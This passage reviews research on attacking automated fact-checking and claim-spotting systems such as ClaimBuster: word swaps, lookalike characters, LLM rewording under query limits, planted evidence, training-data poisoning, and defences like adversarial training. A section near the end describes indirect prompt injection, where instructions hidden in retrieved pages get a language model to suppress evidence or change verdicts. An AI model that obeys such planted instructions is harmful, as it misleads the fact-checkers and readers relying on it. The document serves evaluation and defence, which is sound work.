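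The table shows that a newsroom can't assume that replacing BERT with a larger model will make its tool more robust, even if ordinary accuracy improves. It doesn't show that bigger models are easier to fool, partly because size wasn't the only difference between the models. To save computing power, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma with a less demanding method, at reduced numerical precision.

Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring attacks on the BiLSTM in each of four tasks and judged that 66 of the 80 had kept enough of the original meaning. All 20 propaganda examples passed, but five of the fact-checking examples failed. One attack changed the year of an American film from 1986 to 1987. The model was right to change its answer, because the claim had become false, but BODEGA still recorded a success with a high score. Failures of this kind are probably more common among lower-scoring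 attacks.

### When people checked the meaning

The 2024 edition of CheckThat!, a series of competitions in fact-checking technology, tested that weakness. The organisers used BODEGA for a task on robustness and added a fifth set of texts, tweets about COVID-19. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries from six teams. The winner averaged a BODEGA score of 0.75, compared with 0.43 for BERT-ATTACK.

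The teams attacked the BiLSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that the organisers revealed only a week before the deadline. The organisers had retrained RoBERTa on examples from BERT-ATTACK to make it harder to fool. The retraining helped on propaganda, where BERT-ATTACK changed 32% of RoBERTa's answers compared with 70% of BERT's, but it made no real difference on fact-checking.

The organisers then took 100 successful attacks per team, all on the retrained model's fact-checking answers, and asked people whether the new text still meant the same as the old one. One participant and one organiser judged each pair of texts, and a third person settled disagreements. The first two judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, the differences between teams were enormous:

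| Team | BODEGA score | Answers changed | Meaning kept, according to people | Both (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The last column is the product of the two before it and estimates how often an attack both changed the answer and kept the meaning, which is close to what "attack success rate" should mean. The two teams with the best automatic scores did worst on this measure.

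The automatic scores were misleading because BLEURT gave high similarity scores to changes that altered facts. It gave TextTrojaners' changes an average score of 0.84, although people accepted only 7% of them. The low-ranked entries often altered names, places or dates. A general similarity measure rates 1990 and 1991 as nearly the same word, even though replacing one with the other creates a different claim for a fact-checker. An attack success rate for factual text therefore means little unless people have read the results.

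The remaining successes are still worrying because three teams beat a specially hardened model on at least half of the texts while keeping the meaning. Their average query counts were low, between 43 and 201. But two of the three relied heavily on swapping letters for similar-looking characters, and the third mainly split words with spaces or made similar swaps. The judges assessed whether the meaning survived but did not rate how suspicious the text looked. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that real readers may distrust a post with oddly shaped letters.

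Character changes also require control over the written text. A politician in a televised debate chooses the words, but somebody else produces the closed captions that ClaimBuster processes. The risk is therefore mostly confined to tweets, press releases and other text that reaches the tool exactly as its author typed it.

### Attacks with only 50 queries

Some of the contest entries needed thousands of queries for one text. Against the retrained model, TextTrojaners used an average of 15,458 per rumour thread. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024; conference version November 2025), Przybyła, McGill and Saggion investigated what an attacker could do with far fewer. They estimated that social networks let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day, and they allowed the attacker 50 queries per text in their main tests.

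The TREPAT method uses a language model to rephrase a passage, breaks the result into small changes, and uses the target classifier's score to decide which ones to keep. A simpler version uses the whole rephrased passage. Because a language model can replace several words at once, it can produce changes that aren't possible by swapping single words.

The simple version of TREPAT had the greatest advantage over BERT-ATTACK on long texts. News articles in the test averaged 709 words, and BERT-ATTACK used up all 50 queries without changing any of BERT's answers, while TREPAT changed 30% of them. On fact-checking texts, which averaged 41 words, TREPAT changed 64%, compared with 31% for BERT-ATTACK.

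Propaganda sentences averaged 24 words, so they are the best guide to a claim spotter's usual input. With a cap of 50 queries, the full version of TREPAT still changed 39% of BERT's answers on these sentences, and BERT-ATTACK changed 35%. Without a cap, BERT-ATTACK had changed 70% in the same task, using 80 queries on average, so the cap roughly halved its success.

Two linguists compared TREPAT's rewordings with those of the strongest rival method. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT for preserving meaning between 64% and 75% of the time, depending on the task. They didn't always find its language more natural, and on fact-checking texts they preferred the rival's. These judgements are relative, so they don't show how many rewordings would have passed the stricter test in the 2024 contest. The rival methods were sometimes easy to beat. BERT-ATTACK, for example, replaced the name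 of the newspaper *The Guardian* with the word "forward".

The language models that did the rephrasing had 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, and anyone can use much stronger ones today. Stronger models would probably write more natural sentences, but they might not raise the success rate much, because the six models in the study performed about equally well despite their different sizes.

Przybyła and colleagues argue that criminals couldn't use TREPAT directly, because it needs a numerical score and a platform normally tells its users only whether it has accepted or rejected a post. ClaimBuster, however, gives its users a numerical score.

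### What carries over to claim spotting

None of these studies attacked a claim spotter. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment measuring how often attacks on a check-worthiness model succeed. This is surprising because developers of these tools raised the problem in 2020.

Two groups of researchers could have studied attacks on claim-detection models, but neither seems to have done so. Liu and colleagues' survey omits claim detection and deliberately excludes attacks on general text classifiers, such as those in BODEGA. Researchers who study general classifiers have concentrated on credibility. CheckThat! covered both check-worthiness and robustness in 2024, but its robustness contest didn't target a check-worthiness model. A thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), also covers both, in separate chapters, but its attacks target the model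 that checks claims.

ClaimBuster is probably vulnerable to such attacks. Without direct tests, the best evidence is its strong resemblance to models that researchers have attacked. Meng and colleagues built their claim spotter on the same 110-million-parameter version of BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked with TextFooler. Przybyła and colleagues expect their results for BERT to apply to other systems built on it, because such systems share its weaknesses.

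Predicting how often an attack will succeed is much harder. Vulnerability varied a lot between tasks even with the same model, and it can also depend on the rest of the system. For instance, *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) reports that traditional attacks did only limited damage to fact-checkers that search for evidence. ClaimBuster's training might also help protect it because it included small artificial disturbances, but its developers haven't shown that these protect it from changed words.

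### Small drops in a ranked list

Laboratory tests usually count an attack as successful when it changes the classifier's answer by moving the score across 0.5. On a ranked list, a claim can drop out of view without crossing that threshold. Meng and colleagues ran their newest model on 100 sentences from a Democratic debate in January 2020, chosen so that about half were check-worthy, and the scores clustered near 0 and 1. The sentences at the top of such a list can have very similar scores.

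A rewording that lowers a claim's score from 0.998 to 0.985 might therefore be enough to hide it, but BODEGA would count the attack as a failure because the classifier's answer is still "check-worthy". So the published success rates may understate how easily someone could evade a claim spotter. The attacker would have to guess how the other sentences will score that day, but could aim for a larger drop to leave a margin for error.

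Przybyła and colleagues suggest that a system should be more robust if its model sets priorities for people instead of making the final decision. That is reasonable for content moderation, where a person can look at a flagged post and see the manipulation. In claim spotting, human review protects against silly sentences ranked too high, which fact-checkers can dismiss, but not against important ones ranked so low that fact-checkers never see them.

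BODEGA's targeted tests all involved getting flagged text past the model, which corresponds to evasion. Flooding hardly needs such attacks, because statistics about medieval baking, for example, would score highly without rewording.

### Has the claim become less check-worthy?

A lower score is a mistake only if the new sentence deserves a check as much as the old one did. Consider three ways of rewording "Our oat biscuits outsold every rival's last year":

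- "No competitor sold more oat biscuits than we did last year." This makes practically the same claim, and the same sales figures would settle it. If the score drops sharply, the model has made an error.
- "Our oat biscuits have done wonderfully against the competition." This is vaguer, and a fact-checker might reasonably decide that there is nothing definite to check. The lower score could be correct.
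- "Does anyone sell more oat biscuits than we do?" Meng and colleagues put questions in the class that is not check-worthy, so a low score is correct by their definition. Most customers would still come away believing the claim.

The second and third versions are old habits of advertising and politics, and neither requires access to an API. The second is less persuasive than the original because it replaces a specific boast with a vague one. If a claim spotter pushes speakers towards vagueness, that could count as a modest success. The third is more troubling because the audience still gets the message even though the tool has worked as designed. To address this, the developers would have to change the definition of a check-worthy sentence and label new examples. Training the same model to resist synonyms wouldn't help.

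This problem affects claim spotting more than the tasks in BODEGA. A propagandist can often change the style of a sentence and keep the message, but the cues that make a sentence look check-worthy, such as a number or a definite past event, are often part of the claim. Removing them may weaken the claim as well as lower the score. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, warns that many of its examples change the correct label along with the model's answer. An automatic test on ClaimBuster would probably overcount successes for the same reason.

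*When Claims Evolve* (2025), a study of a related task, offers a better way to judge the results. It tests models that compare texts by meaning on edited versions of claims. Human judges decided whether a fact-check of the original claim would still help to verify the edited one, and an edit counted as valid only if all three judges agreed. By this test, the first rewording in the biscuit example would be valid and the second probably would not. The judges might disagree about the third, which would at least show the developers where their definition differs from the public's understanding.

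Most of what a direct test requires is already freely available, including the attack software and ClaimBuster's code and data. The main expense would be paying fact-checkers to read each pair of sentences, without knowing which was the original, and say whether they would check both.

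## Tests on complete fact-checking systems and live services

Unlike ClaimBuster's claim spotter, a complete fact-checking system also searches for evidence and judges the claim, which gives an attacker more steps to interfere with. Rewording a claim might cause the search to return the wrong pages, or cause the judging model to miss that the right pages contradict the claim. An attacker can also change the evidence instead of the claim.

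The extra steps in a complete system also offer some protection. A classifier may give different results for "our biscuits outsold every rival's" and "our biscuits outperformed every rival's", but a search will probably find the same sales figures for both. An attacker who sees only the verdict also can't tell whether a failed attempt came close to misleading the search, the judging model or neither.

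### Ten true-or-false answers per claim

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested four complete systems. They could see only a verdict of true or false (label-only access) and make at most ten queries per claim. One language model reworded the claim, and another revised the first one's instructions after each failure. The team used 500 political statements that PolitiFact had checked, and the attack cost about $0.30 to $0.50 per claim.

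An earlier version of the study, *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025), describes two of the four targets as "real-world APIs", namely ClaimBuster and Perplexity, a commercial search service built on language models. The other two, Verifact and ICL, were research designs that the team rebuilt with some changes. For example, the team used a cheaper language model for Verifact and replaced ICL's local collection of evidence with Google Search.

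An attack counted as successful if the system judged the original claim correctly but misjudged the reworded one, and the rewording passed automatic checks on meaning and readability. The table compares the results with those of the best older method, which changes single words or letters. The last column shows how often the attack still worked after the team added a defence that simplifies the text first.

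| System | Accuracy before the attack | Success of best older method | Success of rewriting | Success after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.20% | 1.16% | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| Verifact | 82.40% | 2.18% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| ICL | 71.20% | 3.90% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.00% | 26.56% | 97.02% | 58.28% |

Rewriting the claims cut Verifact's accuracy from 82% to about 49% and Perplexity's from 86% to about 69%, assuming that each system still misjudged the claims it had got wrong at the start. About 85% of the claims were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have been more accurate than either system after the rewriting.

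The changes were often in the more harmful direction, from a correct "false" to "true". Verifact's answer changed on about 166 of the 500 claims, but only about 75 of the 500 were true, so at least 91 of the changes must have been of this kind.

Bethany and colleagues link a system's robustness to how it retrieves evidence, how closely it connects retrieval with judgement, and its initial accuracy. Four systems are too few to test these links. Verifact, ICL and Perplexity all searched the live web, and Verifact was easier to fool than ICL despite being more accurate.

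### Why the two versions give different baselines

*CAMOUFLAGE* reports that older attacks succeeded at most 26.56% of the time, while the 2026 version gives a maximum of 3.90%. The underlying results are identical, but the higher figure comes from ClaimBuster, which the 2026 version treats as a legacy system and leaves out of its headline comparison. Excluding ClaimBuster also lowers the new attack's average success rate from 46.92% across all four systems to about 30%.

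The comparison also favours the new attack because the older methods need a numerical score, so the team had to run them on a surrogate model, while the rewriting method got feedback from the real system. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a simpler version of their attack, which never revised its instructions, still succeeded 14.55% to 35.92% of the time on the three modern systems. However, that version could also test its rewordings on the real system, so its results don't separate the effect of better rewording from that of better access.

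### What the 97% measures

ClaimBuster's 97% figure comes from a test of fact_matcher, the part of the service that looks for evidence about a claim by matching words and then returns a verdict. The test didn't involve check-worthiness scores, so the figure doesn't measure how easily someone could evade the claim spotter.

The team also counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer, reasoning that all the claims were checkable. ClaimBuster often gave that answer to reworded claims, so many of the successes were probably cases where it returned no verdict. Neither version of the study gives the number, which matters because a missing verdict is much less harmful than a false claim marked "true".

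The simpler version of the attack succeeded 95% of the time against ClaimBuster, and revising the instructions added only two percentage points, so almost any rewording seems to have been enough for the attack to succeed. Politicians rarely repeat a claim in exactly the same words, so a matcher this sensitive to wording will probably miss many claims that nobody has tried to disguise.

### Do the reworded claims mean the same thing?

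The team used two similarity measures and a yes-or-no judgement from GPT-4o, the language model that also wrote the rewordings, to check whether each rewording kept the original meaning. Three people had judged 200 pairs of claims to set the similarity thresholds, and they agreed fairly well on whether the meaning had survived (kappa = 0.61). But nobody judged the rewordings that succeeded, which matters because many rewordings in the 2024 CheckThat! contest had passed the automatic measure despite changing the facts.

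Successful rewordings used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals. "Our oat biscuits reportedly outsold every rival's" is a weaker claim than the same sentence without "reportedly", and is arguably true if any newspaper has printed the sales claim. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore have been defensible.

The results are also hard to interpret because PolitiFact had already published verdicts on all of these claims, and a system that searches the web may find them. Rewording could then work by hiding the existing article from the search, which would reveal little about how the system handles a new claim. *DECEIVE-AFC*, a separate study of reworded claims, reports that its surrogate model judged 90.5% of the original claims correctly, partly because it could often find fact-checking articles that contained the claim and its verdict.

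### Simplifying the text first

The successful rewordings were longer and harder to read than the originals. On a standard readability scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the originals averaged 64 and the rewordings 40 to 43, roughly the difference between a school textbook and a university one. This suggested a defence in which GPT-4o rewrote each claim in plain language, removing unnecessary complexity and vague qualifiers, before the claim reached the fact-checking system.

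The defence cut the attack's success rate by 65.18% on ICL, from 30.35% to 10.57%, and by about half on Verifact and Perplexity. ClaimBuster remained vulnerable 58% of the time, presumably because a simplified claim still doesn't contain the words its matcher searches for.

The team didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. They simplified rewordings that had already fooled the undefended systems. A real attacker would query the system with the simplifier in place and keep trying until some wording got through both. The 65% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the protection a newsroom would get.

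Chance may also have inflated the figure. Systems that use live search and language models can give different answers to the same text. The attack stopped at the first wrong answer, so it would have counted some answers that were wrong only by chance. Submitting the same rewording again might have produced the right verdict without any simplification. Bethany and colleagues ran the experiment only once, so they can't separate these effects.

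They also give no figures for how the simplifier affects honest claims. Removing a qualifier can change what someone said. For example, if an official says a new road "might" halve journey times, a fact-checker shouldn't check whether it will.

### Attacks that never query the target

The ten-query attack needs access to the target system. *DECEIVE-AFC* tested an attacker without that access, who developed rewordings on a surrogate and then tried them on three research systems that search the web. The test used 1,642 claims, about half of them true.

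The attack succeeded 36.6% of the time on the surrogate and less often on three fact-checking systems: 31.4% on DEFAME, 19.5% on HiSS and 18.8% on LEMMA. DEFAME's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7%, not much better than chance. Older attacks that misspelled words or disguised letters succeeded between 4.3% and 12.1% of the time.

These results are about as high as those Bethany and colleagues got on modern systems, even though the attacker learned nothing from the targets. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the claims and systems differ and *DECEIVE-AFC* relaxed its automatic checks on meaning for the final count and had people review the doubtful cases. Still, they suggest that a fact-checking service can't protect itself just by watching for suspicious queries. *DECEIVE-AFC* proposes training models on reworded claims and checking the search queries a system generates, but it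 tests neither defence.

### Hiding evidence and planting it

Someone whose claim is already in circulation, such as a politician who made it in a televised speech, gains nothing by rewording it, but might try to change the evidence instead. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023) divide such attacks by aim into camouflaging, which hides the evidence a system needs so it can't reach a verdict, and planting, which supplies misleading evidence so it reaches the wrong one.

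Their taxonomy also covers how much of the original text the attackers have to preserve, whether they can replace existing evidence or only add to it, which models they need, and how much they know about the target. They tested the attacks on claims that people had written from Wikipedia articles, using a BERT-based system that judges each claim from up to five retrieved sentences:

| Change to the evidence | Accuracy on true claims | Accuracy on false claims |
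|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Paraphrased to leave out the key fact | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Letters replaced with lookalikes | 25.9% | 42.6% |
| Misleading sentences planted beside the original | not tested | 38.4% |

Camouflaging worked only when the altered sentences replaced the original evidence, and adding them alongside it hardly changed accuracy. Planting worked almost as well with the original evidence still in place, and a single planted sentence cut accuracy on false claims to 44%. Planting is also easier in practice, because an attacker can publish a new web page without having to edit an existing source, such as a statistics office's website.

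Planting was much less effective at discrediting true claims. Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote false alternatives to 150 true claims and generated evidence for the false versions. The system often kept its original verdict, even when most of the retrieved sentences contradicted the claim. They suggest that it based its verdict on any sentence that agreed with the claim and disregarded those that didn't. If so, this would also explain why planted evidence more easily led it to accept false claims.

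Rewording the claims didn't restore the accuracy lost to planted evidence. In one test, accuracy on false claims was 40.5% with the original wording and 39.1% with a paraphrase. Simplifying a claim would therefore probably help little.

Wikipedia was the only source in these experiments, and most claims had very few relevant sentences. A fact-checker who consults several independent sources would be harder to mislead. Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend that automated systems do the same and consider where each piece of evidence comes from.

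### Planted evidence against newer systems

Some newer systems use language-model agents that break a claim into smaller questions and search for an answer to each. *Fact2Fiction* gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker could plant a page in which Connery's friends confirm the story. But if an agent also searches for where the story first appeared, it will find a satirical website, and the planted page won't help the attacker.

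*Fact2Fiction* got around this protection by planting evidence for the smaller questions as well. Against two agent-based systems, DEFAME and InFact, its success rates were 8.9% to 21.2% higher than those of PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack. It could match PoisonedRAG's results with about an eighth of the planted material or less, and existing defences didn't stop it.

The systems' own explanations helped the attacker. If a system rejects the biscuit company's boast because a trade association's figures show another brand ahead, the company knows which figures to dispute. Using these explanations raised the attack's success rate by up to 12.4% when the attacker could plant only a small amount of evidence. Fact-checkers can't easily prevent this by hiding their reasoning, because readers need it to decide whether to trust the verdict.

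Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, misled fact-checking systems by adding only a few passages to the systems' sources, even when the systems also retrieved credible evidence. The planted passages didn't have to outnumber the credible ones. The attack worked with several language models and withstood existing defences. The false information also appeared in the systems' explanations, so anyone who read an explanation to check the verdict would find apparent support for it.

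*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) reports a fall of up to 46.9% in F1, a measure of accuracy that balances missed answers against false alarms. False sentences made up only 7.4% of the evidence collection in that test but filled 35% of the places in the search results. The researchers contaminated only the evidence from which the system learned, and the evidence it retrieved during the final test was clean. The result therefore shows the effect of data poisoning, but not what happens when someone plants a page about a claim the day before a fact-check. The system was also weak before the attack, with an F1 score of 0.28 when choosing between six degrees of truthfulness, and the attack reduced that score to 0.15. On an easier dataset with three verdicts, the largest fall was 15.2%.

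The same study tested filters that try to remove false passages before the system reads them. One existing filter, RAGDefender, had caught 94% of planted passages in its developers' tests, where the passages were often clumsy. It caught only 27% to 38% of the more fluent passages in this study. A new filter, which looks for passages that fit poorly with the rest of the search results, caught 70% to 86% and did not measurably change accuracy when there was no attack. Qazi and colleagues warn that their attacker didn't know about the filter, and that someone who did could write passages that fit in better.

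Defences against planted evidence had received little attention before this. In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues found that existing defences addressed only two of the 13 attacks on evidence.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

A retrieved page can also contain instructions aimed at the language model that reads it, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that many applications put the developer's instructions and text from outside sources into the same prompt, with no reliable way to keep them apart. The model may then follow an instruction from a web page as if the developer had written it. In a fact-checking system, this could suppress evidence or change a verdict.

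*Fact2Fiction* considers instructions aimed at the language model less of a threat than planted evidence. A search for pages about biscuit sales is unlikely to return a bare instruction, because the instruction has little in common with the query, and paraphrasing retrieved text can make many instructions ineffective. That reasoning is weaker for a page that is mostly about biscuit sales, with an instruction somewhere in the middle.

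*Attacks by Content* (2025) points out that defences against prompt injection look for malicious commands, so they can miss false evidence on a page that contains none. It recommends automated fact-checking as the remedy and reports that this reduced the harm in its experiments. But the fact-checker would read material from the same web, so it would also need protection against planted evidence.

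A traditional claim spotter such as ClaimBuster's avoids both problems because it retrieves no evidence and has no instructions to override. A newsroom that asks a general language model to pick out claims also retrieves no evidence, but it risks prompt injection because the press release or social media post it puts into the prompt comes from somebody who may not want to be checked.

### Changing services and missing audiences

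The closest precedent for a live attack on check-worthiness scores comes from content moderation. Google's Perspective API scores online comments from 0 to 1 by how likely readers are to find them toxic. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues at the University of Washington tested it in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took abusive sample phrases from Perspective's website and misspelled the offensive words or added punctuation to them. The scores fell to the level of harmless comments, although people could still read the insults.

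Google later rebuilt Perspective. In 2022, Google researchers described a model that reads text character by character, which should make it less dependent on recognising whole words, and tested it on disguised words. The 2017 results are therefore a poor guide to later versions. Google has since announced that it will shut Perspective down after 2026.

The results on Perplexity and ClaimBuster may date just as quickly. Bethany and colleagues published their paper in April 2026, but its figures appear in the 2025 preprint, so they describe the services as they were in 2025 or earlier. Both the fact-checking systems and the language models available to attackers have improved since then, and it is hard to know which have improved more without a new test.

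Live tests can still reveal things that laboratory tests miss. Attacks that change single words often succeeded in BODEGA, where the attacker could see the classifier's score, but they hardly ever worked on Perplexity. ClaimBuster's matcher handles paraphrases badly, which a study of a single classifier would not have shown. But only two of the systems described here were live fact-checking services. Bethany and colleagues also didn't check whether a wording that fooled one system would fool the others, which matters because someone who publishes a claim has to choose one wording for every fact-checker who might see it.

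None of these experiments showed the altered claims or evidence to a real audience. Abdelnabi and Fritz note that it is hard to measure how long false edits to Wikipedia would survive without making such edits and misleading real readers. It is also unclear whether the reworded claims would still persuade anyone. The successful rewordings were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read, so a claim that a biscuit company got past a fact-checking system could still be too long or unclear to use on a packet.

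## Experiments on the model: training and filtering against manipulation

The operator of a claim spotter can change the model or clean up the text before the model processes it, but can't control how people word their claims or see what they try on a private copy. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) lists similar options for misinformation detectors: modify the data, modify the model or add a separate tool. It repeatedly mentions adversarial training, the method ClaimBuster's developers used.

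### How ClaimBuster's adversarial training works

BERT can't calculate with words directly, so it first turns each word or piece of a word into an embedding, which in ClaimBuster's version is a list of 768 numbers. Let **s** stand for all the embeddings of a sentence, *y* for its correct label and θ for the model's internal weights. Ordinary training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over *N* labelled sentences:

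L_reg = −(1/*N*) Σ log p(*y* | **s**; θ).

p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A sentence with a p of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum, while one with a p of 0.10 adds 2.30, so training concentrates on the sentences the model gets badly wrong.

Adversarial training also penalises the model if it goes wrong when its input moves a short distance in the most damaging direction. The ideal shift would be

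**r**_adv = the **r** that maximises −log p(*y* | **s** + **r**; θ), with ‖**r**‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖**r**‖ is the length of the shift and ε is the greatest length allowed. Meng and colleagues set ε to 2.0.

No formula gives the exact worst shift for a network as complicated as BERT, so the team approximated it. Let **g** be the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a small shift,

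loss at **s** + **r** ≈ loss at **s** + **g** · **r**.

Among all shifts of length ε, the one that points along **g** raises this value the most, so

**r**_adv ≈ ε**g** ÷ ‖**g**‖.

(The paper prints this formula with a minus sign, which would lower the loss, but the surrounding text describes a shift that raises it.) The approximation works only over short distances. If ε is too large, the loss may rise and then fall before the end of the shift.

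The model then reads the shifted sentence, and the team calculated a second loss, L_adv, in the same way as the first. Training minimises the combination

L_reg + λL_adv.

With λ at 0.1, an error on a shifted sentence counted a tenth as much as the same error on the original. The most damaging direction changes as the model learns, so the program has to recalculate the shift at every step. This slows training, but the finished model scores sentences as quickly as one trained normally.

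### A worked example with two numbers

A much smaller, hypothetical model represents each sentence by two numbers. It multiplies them by weights of 3 and 4, respectively, then adds the two products and a constant to get a margin, *m*. The check-worthiness score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*m*). A check-worthy sentence with a margin of 1.0 scores 0.73 and has a loss of 0.31.

The quickest way to raise the loss is to lower the two numbers in the ratio 3 to 4. The weights have a combined length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so with ε = 0.1 the worst shift is

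−0.1 × (3, 4) ÷ 5 = (−0.06, −0.08).

The margin falls by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5, which lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.62 and raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.47. With λ = 0.1, the combined loss is 0.31 + 0.047, or about 0.36. Doubling the shift would bring the margin to zero and the score to 0.5.

The direction of the shift matters. A shift of (0.08, −0.06) is just as long but doesn't change the score, because its two effects cancel out. With thousands of numbers instead of two, the effects of nearly all random shifts mostly cancel out, so the score barely changes. This helps explain why earlier research, which Meng and colleagues cite, found random noise much less useful in training than worst-case shifts.

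### A small gain on ordinary text

Meng and colleagues tested the method on 9,674 debate sentences, of which 2,764 were check-worthy. They divided the sentences into four parts and tested each part on a model trained on the other three. The model reached a macro F1 of 0.8873 with adversarial training and 0.8777 without it. Macro F1 weights performance on check-worthy sentences and on other sentences equally.

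Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The precision and recall figures imply that the plain model wrongly flagged about 526 sentences and the adversarially trained model about 424. But it missed about 14 more check-worthy sentences than the plain model, so it was very slightly worse for someone worried about evasion.

The gain may also be partly luck. BERT adds together three embeddings for each position in the text: one for the word, one for its position and one for the segment, which marks where the sentence ends and the padding begins. The team tried shifting every combination of the three:

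| Embeddings shifted | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Word | 0.887 |
| Segment | 0.886 |
| Word and position | 0.885 |
| Word and segment | 0.883 |
| All three | 0.882 |
| Position | 0.881 |
| Position and segment | 0.878 |
| None (plain model) | 0.878 |

BERT adds its word, segment and position embeddings together, so shifting any one of them by a given amount has the same effect. If the code follows the paper's formulas, the three settings that shift a single embedding are three runs of the same method, and their results differ only by chance. Those results average 0.885, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.877 to 0.893, which just includes the plain model's result.

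The team also chose the best of the seven settings using the same tests that produced the published score. The average score across all seven was 0.883, a little over half the published gain. The paper also lists ten passes through the data for the adversarial model and only five for the plain one. Adversarial training probably helped somewhat, but a repeat with equal training time and several runs of each model could easily find a smaller effect.

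All these tests used sentences as the candidates had spoken them, with none reworded to lower its score. The 0.8873 therefore measures accuracy, not resistance to attack, which Meng and colleagues left to future work.

### From embedding shifts to word swaps

Replacing "outsold" with "outperformed" also moves a sentence's embeddings, because it exchanges one list of 768 numbers for another. The same gradient can estimate how much damage a swap will do:

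change in loss ≈ **g** · (new word's embedding − old word's embedding).

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) used this estimate to find real words that would mislead a fact-checking model when placed in front of many different claims. The model judged whether Wikipedia passages supported a claim, refuted it or did neither. The words cut its F1 from 0.866 to an average of 0.602. An attacker can therefore use weaknesses in the embeddings to find damaging words, which is a reason to expect that training against embedding shifts will also help against word swaps.

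But many of the most effective words, such as "nothing" and "nobody", reverse a claim's meaning, so the model's changed answer was correct. When Atanasova and colleagues also required the new text to stay close in meaning to the original, F1 fell only to 0.763. The difference was greatest in attacks meant to make supported claims look refuted, where F1 was 0.060 without the requirement and 0.702 with it.

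Adversarial training has the same problem. A shift in the embeddings has no dictionary meaning, so the training can't distinguish replacing "outsold" with "outperformed" from adding "not" or removing a number. If the allowed shift (ε) is too small, the training won't cover real synonyms, but if it is too large, the model may learn to ignore words that should affect its answer.

It is hard to say how many word swaps ClaimBuster's ε of 2.0 allows, because Meng and colleagues don't report the distances between synonyms in their model. If each swap moved one word's embedding by a distance *d*, then *k* swaps would move the whole sentence by *d*√*k*. Four swaps would therefore move it by 2.0, exactly the limit, if *d* were 1, and by 4.0 if *d* were 2.

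A real word swap also usually does less damage than the worst possible shift of the same length, because few words lie in the worst direction. This favours the defender. But an attacker can try hundreds of swaps and keep the most effective one, while ClaimBuster's training took only one approximate step per sentence and gave the result a weight of one tenth.

Direct tests on other classifiers are encouraging. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Zongyi Li and colleagues (2021) compared defences under the same word-swapping attacks. Their own method, which trained against embedding shifts and searched for larger shifts over more steps than usual, had the highest accuracy on both altered and unaltered text. They tested on film reviews and news stories sorted by topic, and ClaimBuster's milder version might not do as well.

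Researchers could test whether adversarial training protects ClaimBuster by training its model with and without the adversarial loss, running TextFooler on both versions, and comparing how many claims each one stops flagging.

### Training on real attack examples

Developers can also train the model on attacks. They run an attack on their own model, collect the altered texts that fool it, and add those texts to the training data with the original labels. The model then learns from actual sentences instead of invisible shifts.

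The hardened RoBERTa model in the 2024 CheckThat! contest had this kind of training, and the contestants still fooled it often. Its retraining covered one attack, and the contestants were free to use others.

A single round of retraining may also be too little. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes 20 rounds in which researchers attacked a model with misleading words and then retrained it. Accuracy under attack fluctuated a lot from one round to the next but rose overall, and even the worst of the later results was well above the starting level. The researchers were surprised that the best model had trained only on altered texts.

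Because results fluctuate between rounds, a developer who relies on a single round to decide when to stop could overestimate the protection or give up on a useful method. Developers also learn little about a different attack from several rounds of the same one.

Claim spotting poses an extra difficulty because rewording a claim can make it less check-worthy. If the developers add "Our oat biscuits have done wonderfully against the competition" to the training data with the original boast's label, they will train the model to flag vague claims, and fact-checkers will get more of them every morning. Somebody has to read the altered sentences before they are used for training, so this method is slower and more expensive than ClaimBuster's automatic shifts.

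### Retraining in rounds

People can write the attacks as well. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) describes a BERT-based system for detecting offensive messages. The researchers paid online workers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the system would mark as safe. They trained a new model on those messages, gave it to the workers to break, and repeated the process for three rounds.

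From the second round on, a message counted only if it fooled both the original model and the latest one. The workers therefore couldn't reuse a trick that the previous round had fixed or exploit a weakness that only the retraining had introduced. The second restriction is a limitation, because real attackers face only the current model and could exploit a new weakness.

A newsroom could run a similar exercise by asking its fact-checkers to write sentences that they would certainly check but that the tool ranks low. These examples would be reliably labelled and would probably include the questions and hints that automatic attacks miss. Opening the exercise to the public would bring in more ideas but also increase the risk of data poisoning. A group could submit trivial sentences about one subject as important claims that the tool had missed, and so train it to flood fact-checkers with similar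 ones.

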